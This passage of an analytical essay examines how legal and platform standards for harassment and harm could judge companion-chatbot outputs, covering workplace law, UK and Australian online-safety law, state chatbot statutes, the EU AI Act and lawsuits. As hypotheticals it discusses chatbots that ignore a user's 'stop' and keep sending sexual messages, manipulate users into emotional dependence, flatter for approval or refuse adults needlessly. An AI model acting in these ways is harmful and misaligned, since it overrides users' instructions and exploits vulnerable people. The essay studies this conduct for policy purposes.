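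The company argued on appeal that taking her perception into account could let a subjective test in "by the back door". The appeal tribunal saw no real difficulty, because the victim must actually have felt that the conduct violated her dignity and that feeling must have been reasonable. If she was unreasonably prone to take offence, her claim would fail even if her feelings were genuine.

The 2010 Act changed the wording, and a teacher with dyspraxia argued that reasonableness was now only one factor among three. The appeal tribunal rejected this in 2019 and called reasonableness "effectively determinative", as Ludlow describes in *s.26 Harassment*. The claimant's perception is also essential, as the law firm Freeths explains in *Perception discrimination is a necessary element of harassment*, a note on a case against Royal Mail. Gossip that an employee never hears about therefore cannot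 be harassment through its effect, although on Feinberg's account it could still harm her reputation.

British law also requires both findings when the claim is about effect. *The Future of Equality*, from the UK think tank Policy Exchange, objects that the claimant's perception sometimes reduces the role of objective assessment. Individual tribunals may have made that mistake, but the appeal decisions make reasonableness the final test.

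Unlike American law, British law has no "severe or pervasive" requirement, so Miss Dhaliwal could win a claim over one sentence that would almost certainly have failed in the United States. Not every unfortunate remark is unlawful, though. In *Quality Solicitors CMHT v Tunstall*, a tribunal upheld a complaint about the words "She is Polish but very nice". The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision, holding that no tribunal applying the law correctly could have found that this single remark had the required effect.

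Someone who sets out to violate a colleague's dignity can be liable on that purpose alone, even if he fails, so an unbothered worker could in principle win. The appeal tribunal in *Dhaliwal* expected such claims to be rare, since people who are not affected seldom bring them. As with the idea of process harm, the attempt is wrong whatever its result. This rule would be hard to apply to a chatbot's output, because a judge would have to establish the purpose of the people who designed or instructed the chatbot.

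### The law in 2026

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published guidance on harassment in 2024. Texas and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sued over the guidance's treatment of gender identity. In May 2025 a federal court struck out parts of the guidance, and on January 22, 2026 the EEOC rescinded the rest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EEOC did not say whether its 1990 guidance was back in force. According to *Sexual Harassment*, a page on the employment-law site elinfonet, the main remaining authorities are a 1980 regulation and the court decisions.

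The requirement to prove both halves of the test comes from the Supreme Court, so the rescission does not affect it. But someone drafting a chatbot policy should check where their examples came from, because a checklist copied from the 2024 guidance now cites a document the agency has withdrawn.

*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) may matter more. The Supreme Court held that a worker alleging discrimination in a job transfer need only show "some harm" that left her worse off in her job. Bloomberg Law's *Justices’ New Bias Test Poised to Upend Workplace Harassment Bar* (2025) reported that the decision had led federal courts to reconsider the threshold for harassment.

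The argument for lowering the "severe or pervasive" threshold starts from the statute, under which harassment and transfers both count as discrimination because they change the "terms, conditions, or privileges" of a job. If a slightly worse transfer is enough, it seems odd to require that harassment be severe or pervasive. The best reply is that a transfer changes someone's job by definition, while a rude remark may not. On this view, courts use "severe or pervasive" to decide whether the job has changed at all, and *Muldrow* governs only how harmful the change must be.

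In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service still gave "severe or pervasive" as the test. If courts lower that threshold, more claims will pass the objective half of the test, and more will probably depend on the worker's own perception.

### Applying the test to a chatbot

Nobody can bring a hostile-environment claim against a chatbot, because Title VII regulates employers and the company behind a companion app does not employ its users. An employer that made its staff work with a chatbot that kept propositioning them might face a claim, since employers can be liable for negligently letting customers harass their workers. But it is uncertain whether a court would treat software like a customer. For everyone else, the cases provide, by analogy, questions to ask about an output, and the answers have no legal force of their own.

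Suppose the companion app sent its distressed user sexual messages on twenty evenings in the month after she typed "stop". She plainly found the messages distressing, so the judge has to decide whether a reasonable person in her position would find them severe or pervasive.

Frequency also matters for chatbots, but counting separate occasions is fairer than counting messages. One evening's chat can contain more messages than a colleague would send in a year, so a message count would make many chatbots look worse than Hardy. Mistreatment on twenty evenings in a month comes close to the daily mistreatment that courts have called pervasive.

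The severity of a chatbot's messages matters too. The Ninth Circuit said in *Ellison* that the more serious the conduct is, the less often it needs to happen. A judge would want to see many evenings of mild innuendo, but one message describing in detail how the user would be raped might be enough. But the same words are often less threatening from a chatbot than from a colleague. When Gray gave Ellison his note, he followed her into the hallway and demanded that she talk to him, which a chatbot cannot do. Hardy made many of his remarks in front of other people, whereas a conversation with a companion app is usually private.

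Persistence after an objection may be the most useful factor. Gray wrote his letter after Ellison had asked a colleague to tell him to stop, and Hardy started again after promising Harris that he would stop. In each case, the earlier objection made the later conduct harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, and the same is true of messages a chatbot sends after the user has told it to stop.

A company might reply that the model had no intent behind the messages and simply failed to follow an instruction given much earlier. The majority in *Ellison* would not have accepted that defence. They noted that Gray may have wished Ellison no harm, and held that even well-intentioned compliments can amount to harassment if a reasonable victim would find them severe or pervasive enough. British judges give intention more weight. In *Dhaliwal*, the appeal tribunal observed that a remark may hurt less if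 it was evidently innocent. A user who knows she is talking to software might reasonably be less hurt by one crude message, but that excuse is weaker when she has received twenty.

The closest equivalent to interference with work is probably that the messages stopped the user from using the app for what she wanted. Someone who signed up to practise conversation and has to fend off sexual advances every evening has lost much of the app's benefit, whether or not she becomes ill.

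The requirement that harassment be based on a protected characteristic does not carry over to chatbots. In *Oncale*, the central issue was whether members of one sex faced worse conditions than the other. A chatbot that propositioned men and women equally might therefore pass that part of the test, but an evaluator has no reason to excuse it, because equal treatment does not remove the harm. However, dropping this requirement removes one of the two limits that Scalia relied on to keep the law from becoming a general civility code. The severity threshold is then the only limit left, and if a policy writer lowers that as well, the rule may cover the remark about the haircut.

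The other major difference is how hard it is to leave. Vinson said she gave in because she was afraid of losing her job. Ellison's employer moved her to another office at her request, but the Ninth Circuit did not accept this as a solution, because a victim should not have to work somewhere less desirable on account of the harasser. Most chatbot users can close the app without losing their income, which is a reason to require more serious conduct before calling the exchange abusive. That reason is weaker when someone depends on a companion chatbot for emotional support, and a judge can treat this dependence as part of the user's position.

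Harassment law also separates whether the environment was abusive from whether the employer was responsible. An employer that takes reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly may avoid liability, even if harassment occurred. Chatbot evaluations should likewise separate harm from responsibility. A company's quick repair is a good reason to treat it leniently, but it does not make the earlier messages harmless. The quality of the complaints process also matters. In *Meritor*, the bank pointed out that Vinson had never used its grievance procedure. The US Supreme Court was not persuaded, since the procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. An app that lets users object only by telling the chatbot has a similar defect.

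Government regulators also face a free speech problem, because chatbot harassment consists entirely of words and images. Burns notes that many people questioned whether basing a harassment finding on the victim's interpretation of speech violates the US First Amendment. In its *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, the UK government likewise expects courts to balance freedom of expression against the right not to be offended. The objective half of the test offers some protection, since a speaker can at least try to anticipate a reasonable person's reaction. A private company writing rules for its own chatbot has more freedom than a regulator.

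The hardest part to transfer to chatbots is the requirement that the victim be upset. The Supreme Court derived it from a law about working conditions, so a company or regulator that adopts it for chatbots needs a separate reason. The requirement would also reject far more cases than it does in court. People who sue have nearly always objected, but an evaluator who samples a thousand conversations will find few complaints. A test that strictly required both parts would count most of the remaining outputs as harmless only because nobody had recorded a reaction.

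## Writing the standard into content-moderation rules

Long before companion chatbots existed, social media companies judged material without a record of how anyone reacted to it. Most of their rules, like most online-safety laws, describe forbidden content or its likely effect and seldom depend on how one reader felt.

Platforms moderate by general rules rather than each user's reaction partly because of scale. Facebook took down 9.2 million pieces of bullying and harassment content in the third quarter of 2021, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), and no team of reviewers could have asked the people who saw them how they felt. Like the objective test, content rules are also consistent and give fair notice, so people can work out before posting whether an insult will stay up.

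A post encouraging suicide can do its damage before anyone reports it, so a platform that waits for complaints will often act too late. Governments have pushed companies to act sooner. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2017 German law required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, shifting the burden of moderation from users to companies.

A company that moderates content before anyone complains has to predict how people will respond to it, and its rules have to specify which people. Lawmakers in Britain and Australia have tried several ways of doing this.

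### An adult of ordinary sensibilities

The UK government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. It covered illegal content and also lawful content that could seriously affect adults, which became known as "legal but harmful". Lawful content qualified if a platform had reasonable grounds to believe that it carried a material risk of a significant adverse physical or psychological impact on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities". *The Lost Clause* (Colegate, 2023) explains that the draft used the same formula for children.

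This test is objective, and a platform can apply it in advance. If material was likely to affect people with a certain characteristic in particular, the platform had to assume that the imagined adult had that characteristic.

The companion app sent sexual messages on twenty evenings after its user typed "stop". Under this wording, the company would ask whether such messages could significantly affect an ordinary adult, or perhaps a lonely one, if lonely people were especially likely to suffer from them. It would not matter that the unbothered user rolled her eyes or that the habituated user had stopped noticing. The remark about the haircut would fall well short of that threshold. Mild messages would be harder to judge, because an ordinary adult might find twenty evenings of innuendo tiresome without suffering a significant psychological impact.

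By July 2022 the Bill had replaced the phrase with "material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults" (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2022, *Online Safety Bill and the “harmful but legal” debate*). Four months later the government dropped the adult duty.

Opponents of the duty feared that companies would delete too much. The Free Speech Union's *Evidence to the Online Safety Bill Committee* argued that platforms risked high fines for leaving harmful material up but were unlikely to be fined for removing lawful speech. The campaign group also expected "subjective complaints of 'harm'" to overload platforms, and wanted to limit complaints to the types of content that ministers had listed. In other words, it feared that the complaints process would let users' own reactions decide what counted as harmful, even though the definition was objective.

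The group also proposed changing the definition to cover harm to "each of an appreciable number of adults", so that harm to a minority would not meet it. The change would probably have failed, since a minority can still be an appreciable number.

Woods and colleagues thought that critics had misread the Bill. It required the largest companies to tell users about harmful material and how they would treat it, and a government amendment in July 2022 made clear that the companies could choose to do nothing about it. "Hurt feelings" would not have met the definition of harmful material, which required a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of people.

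They were right about the definition, which did not depend on anyone's feelings. The Free Speech Union's point about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a cautious company might delete borderline posts to avoid arguing about them with a regulator.

The government dropped the duty, citing free speech. JURIST's *UK government removes ban on ‘legal but harmful’ content* describes the replacement, a "triple shield" meant to give adults more control over what they see. Despite that headline, the Bill had never banned such content.

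User controls differ from both tests because a company can act on them before the chatbot sends anything, as when an adult switches off sexual content. On a companion app, such a setting would protect users whether or not the content would upset them. It would not help someone who wanted romance in general and objected only to what the chatbot said one evening.

### Counting the children at risk

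The Online Safety Act 2023 kept the protections for children. It lists several kinds of content that are harmful to them, such as material promoting suicide or eating disorders, and also covers any other kind that presents a "material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children".

A platform applying this wording estimates how many children a type of content would seriously harm, instead of imagining how it would affect one ordinary child. The difference matters when content is dangerous to only a few children. Suppose a type of chatbot reply about dieting would seriously harm one child in 200, and a million children receive it. The reply would not affect an ordinary child, but it would seriously harm 5,000 children, which is surely an appreciable number. The new wording can protect vulnerable children whom the old wording might have missed, without letting one child's unusual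 reaction determine whether content counts as harmful.

The weakness is that nobody knows how many children make up an "appreciable" number. Colegate argues that the change made the law less workable. She cites a 2021 survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which 17% of young people had seen something online that made them uncomfortable and 20% something scary or troubling. She suggests that such experiences could count as psychological harm. Some could, but discomfort alone does not show that the harm was significant.

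Colegate welcomes another change in the later Bill, which recognised that harm can come from how content reaches people, for example when someone receives it repeatedly. The Act kept this provision. The provision suits the companion app well, because one sexual message might be trivial to a seventeen-year-old but the same message every evening is not.

Parliament wrote these duties mainly for material that people share with one another or find through search, so a private chatbot may fall outside them. A company can still model its own rules on the wording. It would then estimate how many people are likely to receive a given kind of reply, because each reply has only one reader.

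### The people likely to receive a message

Criminal law offers another way to choose the reference person. In July 2021 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed an offence of sending a message "likely to cause harm to a likely audience". The sender would also have had to intend such harm and have no reasonable excuse. The proposal defined harm as psychological harm amounting to at least serious distress. The idea came from a New Zealand statute.

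The offence would have replaced parts of two older laws described in Higson-Bliss's *Prosecuting Communication Offences*. The Malicious Communications Act 1988 covers indecent or grossly offensive messages sent to cause distress or anxiety, whether or not the recipient feels any. Under the Communications Act 2003, a grossly offensive or menacing message can be criminal even if a third party intercepts it. Neither Act defines those terms, and the results have been erratic. Two courts convicted a man named Chambers of sending a menacing message before the High Court accepted that he had been joking.

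A "likely audience" is more specific than an ordinary adult. If someone messages a person he knows was recently bereaved, the message is judged by its likely effect on her. This standard suits a chatbot, whose audience is normally a single user it may have talked to for months. If the user has mentioned a history of self-harm, a judge would take that into account. He could judge an output harmful before it hurt her, and even if she responded calmly.

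The intent requirement would be a much greater obstacle. Prosecutors would have to show that a person meant the chatbot's message to cause serious distress, but a company whose model ignored the word "stop" has usually just built it badly. A content policy can borrow the wording on likely harm and leave out intent, since its aim is to fix the product rather than punish anyone.

Higson-Bliss thought the proposal still risked criminalising too much speech. The government put a version of it in the Online Safety Bill but removed it in November 2022, along with the adult duty, again to protect free speech. Kemi Badenoch, a prominent Conservative critic of the Bill, had said Parliament should not be "legislating for hurt feelings". This was a little odd, because the government kept the old offences of sending grossly offensive messages, which don't require even a likelihood of harm. The phrase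 "likely audience" remained in a narrower offence of sending messages the sender knows are false.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 tailors the test more closely to the individual. It lets a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order the removal of abuse aimed at a particular adult if "an ordinary reasonable person in the position of the particular Australian adult" would regard the material as menacing, harassing or offensive. An ordinary reasonable person must also conclude that it was probably meant to cause that adult serious harm. Serious harm to mental health does not include ordinary emotional reactions such as mere distress, fear or anger.

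Both requirements are objective, but the process starts with a complaint, normally from the target, who must usually have complained to the platform first. The target's objection brings the case to the regulator but does not help decide it, so a user who was not bothered could also succeed if she complained.

The words about the adult's position work well for the companion app's messages because they allow a judge to consider that the user had typed "stop" and relied on the app for company. A reasonable person in that position would probably find twenty evenings of sexual messages harassing. The case would still fail on intent, as one against a human speaker did in 2025, when an Australian tribunal cancelled a removal notice over a post that misgendered a transgender man. The tribunal was not satisfied that an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the writer had intended serious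 harm.

### Where the target's report decides

Some platform rules do give the target a decisive say. Under Meta's *Bullying and harassment* rules as of August 2026, the company removes the worst abuse without hearing from the target but acts on other content only after the target reports it. Meta says a report "helps us understand that the person targeted feels bullied or harassed". The examples below apply to people who are not public figures.

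| Content about a private person | When Meta removes it: adult target | When Meta removes it: target under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack based on their experience of sexual assault | Without a report | Without a report |
| Targeted cursing | Only after the target reports it | Without a report |
| Neutral or positive description of their looks | Only after the target reports it | Only after the target reports it |
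| Allegation of a crime | Not under these rules | Without a report |

Friends swear at each other affectionately, and the target can tell affection from cruelty when a reviewer who sees only the words cannot. Meta gives children more protection without requiring them to report anything, presumably because a bullied child may be too frightened to do so.

In form this is a conjunctive hybrid, since the content must belong to a listed category and the target must also object. But some categories are so broad that the objection nearly decides the outcome by itself. A friendly comment about someone's new haircut is a positive description of their looks, so the unusually sensitive man could have it removed from Facebook if another person had posted it. He would lose under every legal wording discussed so far. Meta can be this generous because deleting one comment does very little harm and does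 not label its author a harasser. A company that used the same rule to count how often its chatbot harmed people would get a misleading total.

The rules on sexual contact are closest to the running example. Meta removes sexually harassing messages once the recipient, or someone authorised to act for them, confirms that the contact is unwanted. The recipient does not have to be distressed. The unbothered user, who typed "stop" because the subject bored her, could truthfully confirm that she did not want the messages. The habituated user could too, but he has given up complaining, so someone would have to ask him.

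Reliance on reports also affects the statistics. Meta's 2021 post put bullying and harassment at 14 to 15 of every 10,000 content views on Facebook, but excluded anything that reviewers could judge only with information from the target. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that such abuse is "highly personal by nature" and therefore hard to detect automatically. Scans of chatbot transcripts will miss some harm for the same reason, so their counts will be incomplete.

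### Perspective and the reader who leaves

For years, many researchers and companies used the same tool, Perspective, to detect harmful language. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help publishers manage their comment sections. Perspective gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

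Although leaving is a reaction, the test is objective because the definition concerns what "someone" is likely to do. Read literally, it requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people who labelled the training examples were instructed that they could call a comment toxic if it met either requirement. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, also describes the scores as based on comments that people had called toxic "or" likely to make someone leave. The tool's scores were therefore based on a broader standard than the definition its users read.

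The assumption about leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some readers evidently stay because of the hostility. The assumption is even weaker for companion chatbots, because a user who depends on one may put up with messages that make her feel sick. Other users may leave because they have made friends or grown bored. Whether people stay is therefore poor evidence of whether a chatbot has treated them well.

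Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had nevertheless used the tool to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 research papers that used it to evaluate language models.

Perspective had serious limits in that role. It scores a short text by itself, so a sexual message gets the same score whether it follows an invitation or the word "stop". Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity rates from different years may therefore not be comparable.

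Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, because demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to check old results by running the texts through Perspective again.

### What changes when the speaker is a chatbot

All these rules deal with people writing to or about other people. Chatbot conversations differ in ways that affect which wording of a rule will work.

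Chatbot conversations are usually private. On a public page, bystanders can report abuse that the victim ignores, but nobody except the user sees what a companion app sends. If the company acts only on reports, it relies on a user who may be too embarrassed, tired or dependent on the app to make one. Deleting a message afterwards also achieves little, because its only reader has already read it, so a useful rule has to influence what the model writes next.

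The user has also usually asked for the output, or for something like it. A content rule that ignores the request will prohibit sexual role-play between an adult and an app the adult chose for that purpose. But users can withdraw a request, and the transcript shows when they do. A policy writer can therefore define the violation as continuing sexual talk after the user has asked the chatbot to stop. A moderator can check this from the text without guessing at anyone's feelings, and the answer is the same whether the user is distressed, unbothered or habituated.

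Finally, a chatbot's messages come from the company's own product. Much of the resistance to the UK Bill came from the fear that platforms would silence their users, but changing how a chatbot replies doesn't stop any user from speaking. Still, the Free Speech Union is right that freedom of expression includes receiving information, and an overcautious chatbot can refuse an adult something she has good reason to want. The company also has less of an excuse than a social network, which can say that a stranger wrote the message, because the maker of a companion app chose the model, its instructions and its safety features.

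### What developers' own policies require

AI developers usually publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model. These policies would cover a man who had a chatbot write threats to his former wife, but they are less useful when the problem is the chatbot's reply to its user. Some developers also publish a description of how the model itself should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

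The 2025 version firmly prohibited helping with violence, terrorism and child abuse, among other things. These prohibitions depended on the kind and severity of the harm, so they applied even if the user was satisfied. Below them were defaults that users could change. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to override the default against swearing. The user's wishes largely decided matters of taste, but the model was meant to infer them from instructions and context rather than wait to see whether anyone was upset. In March 2026 OpenAI defended this deference to users, saying that training a model to follow the company's own view of what was good for society would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

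OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The guidance now follows five values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Foreseeable consequences and social norms belong to an objective test, while attention to circumstances brings the reasonable person closer to the actual user.

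The revised document also warns against relying on a user's first reaction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should also consider how the user might respond after learning something relevant or taking time to think. For instance, it can point out that a user may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

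This is a third approach because it concerns what a particular user would think on reflection. A smoker who wants both a cigarette and to quit is a similar case. The approach gives an evaluator good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as proof that a reply was harmless, but no way to measure what the user would have thought later. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

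In the running example, a model that followed the document would rarely need to decide what counts as harm. "Stop" is an instruction, and under the 2025 version a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person, so ignoring it is a failure whether the user is frightened or bored.

That protection has two gaps. The 2025 version acknowledged that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process in full, the oldest parts tend to drop out, perhaps including the "stop". It also ranked app developers' instructions above users' instructions, and Mowshowitz reports that this order is basically unchanged. If a companion app's developer told the model to keep flirting whatever the user said, the developer's instruction would take priority under that ranking alone. The user would then have to rely on OpenAI's higher-ranking rules, and someone would have to decide whether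 the messages were harmful enough to break them.

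## Checking what chatbot statutes and lawsuits ask

A company can change its own rules at any time, so users and governments also turn to the law. Very few of the laws that apply to chatbots depend on whether the user was upset. Most set an objective standard for the company or its product, and the user's own experience matters mainly when a court decides whether she may sue and how much money she should get.

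### Three state laws

California adopted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and Oregon and Washington followed in March 2026. The table lists the main terms of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) gives the laws' effective dates.

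| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| When the operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled | If a reasonable person would think it was human | Always, at the start and every three hours |
| When extra duties to minors apply | The operator knows the user is a minor | The operator knows or has reason to believe it | The operator knows it, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
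| Private lawsuits | Anyone with an "injury in fact" | Anyone who lost money or property or has another "injury in fact" | Under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Minimum damages | $1,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation | None in the chatbot law |

These terms are best checked in the statutes themselves. Gluck's overview attributes fixed damages to Washington and leaves out Oregon, but the $1,000 is in Oregon's law.

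In California and Oregon, the duty to disclose depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so parties can dispute when it applies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI, cites an experiment in which people judged one of the company's models to be human more often than they judged a real person to be. But those people didn't know which of their two partners was the machine. An operator whose app calls itself an AI companion could argue that people who download it know it is a machine, and that no reasonable user would be misled. Washington avoids this dispute by requiring the notice for everyone, although that includes some reminders that most adults don't need.

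The laws do more to protect children. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures against eight "manipulative engagement techniques", including excessive praise meant to create attachment, feigned loneliness when the user wants to leave, encouraging a child to keep things from her parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The requirement applies even if the child isn't distressed and doesn't complain, which makes it close to a rule against process harm. But the law describes these techniques as ones that "cause" the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship, and a company might argue that a guilt-inducing message the child ignored did neither.

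Oregon's equivalent is harder to interpret. If the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. The law's examples include simulated emotional dependence and sexual innuendo, but innuendo doesn't make anyone think that a chatbot is human. A court could treat everything on the list as forbidden, or only the items that would mislead a reasonable person. Legislators seem more likely to have intended the first reading, because the second would allow a chatbot to flirt with a child as long as it kept disclosing that it was software.

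The three laws offer little protection to the adults in the running example, who received sexual messages after typing "stop", because the limits on sexual messages protect only minors. If the user were sixteen and the operator knew it, whether the messages were covered would depend on the state. Washington covers "suggestive dialogue" and Oregon covers innuendo, while California covers only sexual images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. In all three states, coverage would not depend on whether the minor was frightened or bored, or had typed "stop".

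### Who can sue

The user's own experience matters again when she tries to sue. California and Oregon both require an injury in fact. Neither law defines the term, but American courts generally use it to mean a concrete harm to the person suing, rather than an objection on principle. A sixteen-year-old frightened by a chatbot therefore has a plausible claim, but a bored one may not, even if the company broke the law in the same way.

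The minimum payment helps people whose injury is real but hard to price, but neither law specifies how to count violations. In Oregon, twenty evenings of innuendo could lead to a minimum payment of $1,000 or $20,000, depending on whether a court counts one failure to take reasonable measures or twenty.

Washington's law makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, which the state attorney general can enforce. Private plaintiffs must show an injury to their "business or property", which the state's Supreme Court has held does not include personal injury. A teenager who paid for a subscription might qualify, but one who used a free app and whose only harm was lost sleep probably would not. She would have to rely on the attorney general to enforce the law, as would anyone who was not bothered.

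### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's rule covers adults as well as children but has a higher threshold. Article 5 of the AI Act bans two practices that could involve a chatbot. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second is exploiting a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" to materially distort their behaviour. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

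The ban covers a system that has the distortion as either its objective or its effect, so the company does not need to have intended it. The ban also applies whether or not anyone is upset.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them. On material distortion, they draw on EU consumer law, where the usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer. They recognise physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Whether a harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Small effects can add up, so if a companion app made a user feel guilty for leaving each night, over a year she might lose enough sleep to be significantly harmed.

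The first ban refers to causing people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, so it probably doesn't cover failed attempts, such as the manipulative sales pitch that the woman laughed at before closing the app. If someone did buy the course, it would still be difficult to prove that manipulation caused the purchase, because Google DeepMind found it hard to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion in its experiments.

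The second ban does not contain that wording about a decision, but it protects only certain groups. Under the guidelines, "social or economic situation" has a narrow meaning that includes poverty but not loneliness alone, which can affect anyone. A companion app that exploits lonely adults would have to fall under the ban on manipulation instead.

Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. National authorities enforce them and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the complaint only starts the process, as with Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

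### The reasonable consumer

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026) points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The advocacy group wants Congress to require companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and to publish safety test results. Foreseeable harm is an objective standard, so a company could breach it before any child had complained.

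In the meantime, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled. It also does not protect people from every misunderstanding. Its standard example is the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

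When a company targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group, rather than an ordinary adult, would understand the claim. Terminally ill people, for instance, may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. If a company advertises a companion app to recently widowed people as a friend who truly cares, the FTC could ask how a reasonable person in that group would understand the claim, and that person may be more likely than an ordinary adult to believe it. Because the test depends on whom the company targets, it does not change for a vulnerability that one user has told nobody about.

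Deception covers false claims, such as a chatbot's assertion that it is a qualified therapist. For the unwanted sexual messages, the FTC would more naturally use its power over unfair practices. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The users had already typed "stop", the obvious way to avoid the messages, which would weaken a company's argument that adults can avoid them by closing the app.

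It is more doubtful that the injury was substantial. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC said that emotional impact and other subjective harms would not ordinarily be enough, and that it would not ban an advertisement merely because it offends some viewers' tastes. But a small harm to many people can be enough, so evidence that an app ignores "stop" from every user would help more than one user's account of how she felt.

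Only the FTC can enforce the federal statute, but the states have similar laws. Florida's attorney general relies on one with almost the same definition of deception.

### Conduct and injury in ordinary lawsuits

Most people who sue a chatbot company claim that it was negligent or that its product was defective, rather than relying on these statutes. Courts judge both claims by an objective standard and require proof of actual injury.

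In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her harm. Much of the argument concerns decisions the company made before the user typed anything. For example, Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI tested its model GPT-4o for one week, when proper testing needed months, because it wanted to launch a day before Google released a competing model.

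A design-defect claim concerns the product rather than the care that went into it. Florida argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits, and that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. These tests can give different results. If people get used to chatbots that flirt, flatter and ignore instructions, an ordinary consumer will expect less, and companies will pass the first test more easily. Those lower expectations would not change whether a safer design was possible.

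Courts judge these claims much as they judge workplace harassment claims, except that the plaintiff has to prove she was injured, not that she found the treatment abusive. The man who thanked a chatbot for wrong advice about his heart medicine would fail a test like the one in *Harris*, but he could win a negligence claim if the advice made him ill. The unbothered user would probably lose under both, because she was neither upset nor injured.

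### Taking the victim as found

Once a plaintiff shows that a company wrongfully injured her, the company usually has to pay for the whole injury, even if a tougher person would have suffered less. Lawyers call this the eggshell-skull rule, or taking the victim as found. A well-known example is *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), in which a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. The classmate's leg was already infected from an earlier injury, and he lost the use of it. The court held the kicker responsible for all the harm, although he could not have foreseen it. Courts apply the same rule in negligence cases.

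The rule affects only how much a defendant pays after a judge or jury has decided, by an objective standard, that the defendant did something wrong. It therefore does not bring in the user-reaction test, although it may seem to. If a chatbot carelessly encourages a depressed man to hurt himself and he does, the company cannot reduce the damages by arguing that a happier user would have ignored it. The rule does not help the man upset by the remark about his haircut, because complimenting a haircut was not careless.

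Courts are more cautious when the only injury is emotional. Many apply the rule only if an ordinary person would have suffered serious distress. They can often make an exception when the defendant knew that the plaintiff was unusually sensitive.

The rule also does not settle what caused the harm. A company can still argue that the user was already so ill that the harm would have happened without the chatbot. Causation may be the hardest question in suicide cases, and neither the objective test nor the user-reaction test resolves it.

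### The case against Character.AI

No court has yet had to work through all of this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known chatbot case. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024, alleging that it was responsible for the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

In May 2025 a federal trial judge, Anne Conway, refused the company's request to dismiss the case. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's product liability claims, so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The company had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

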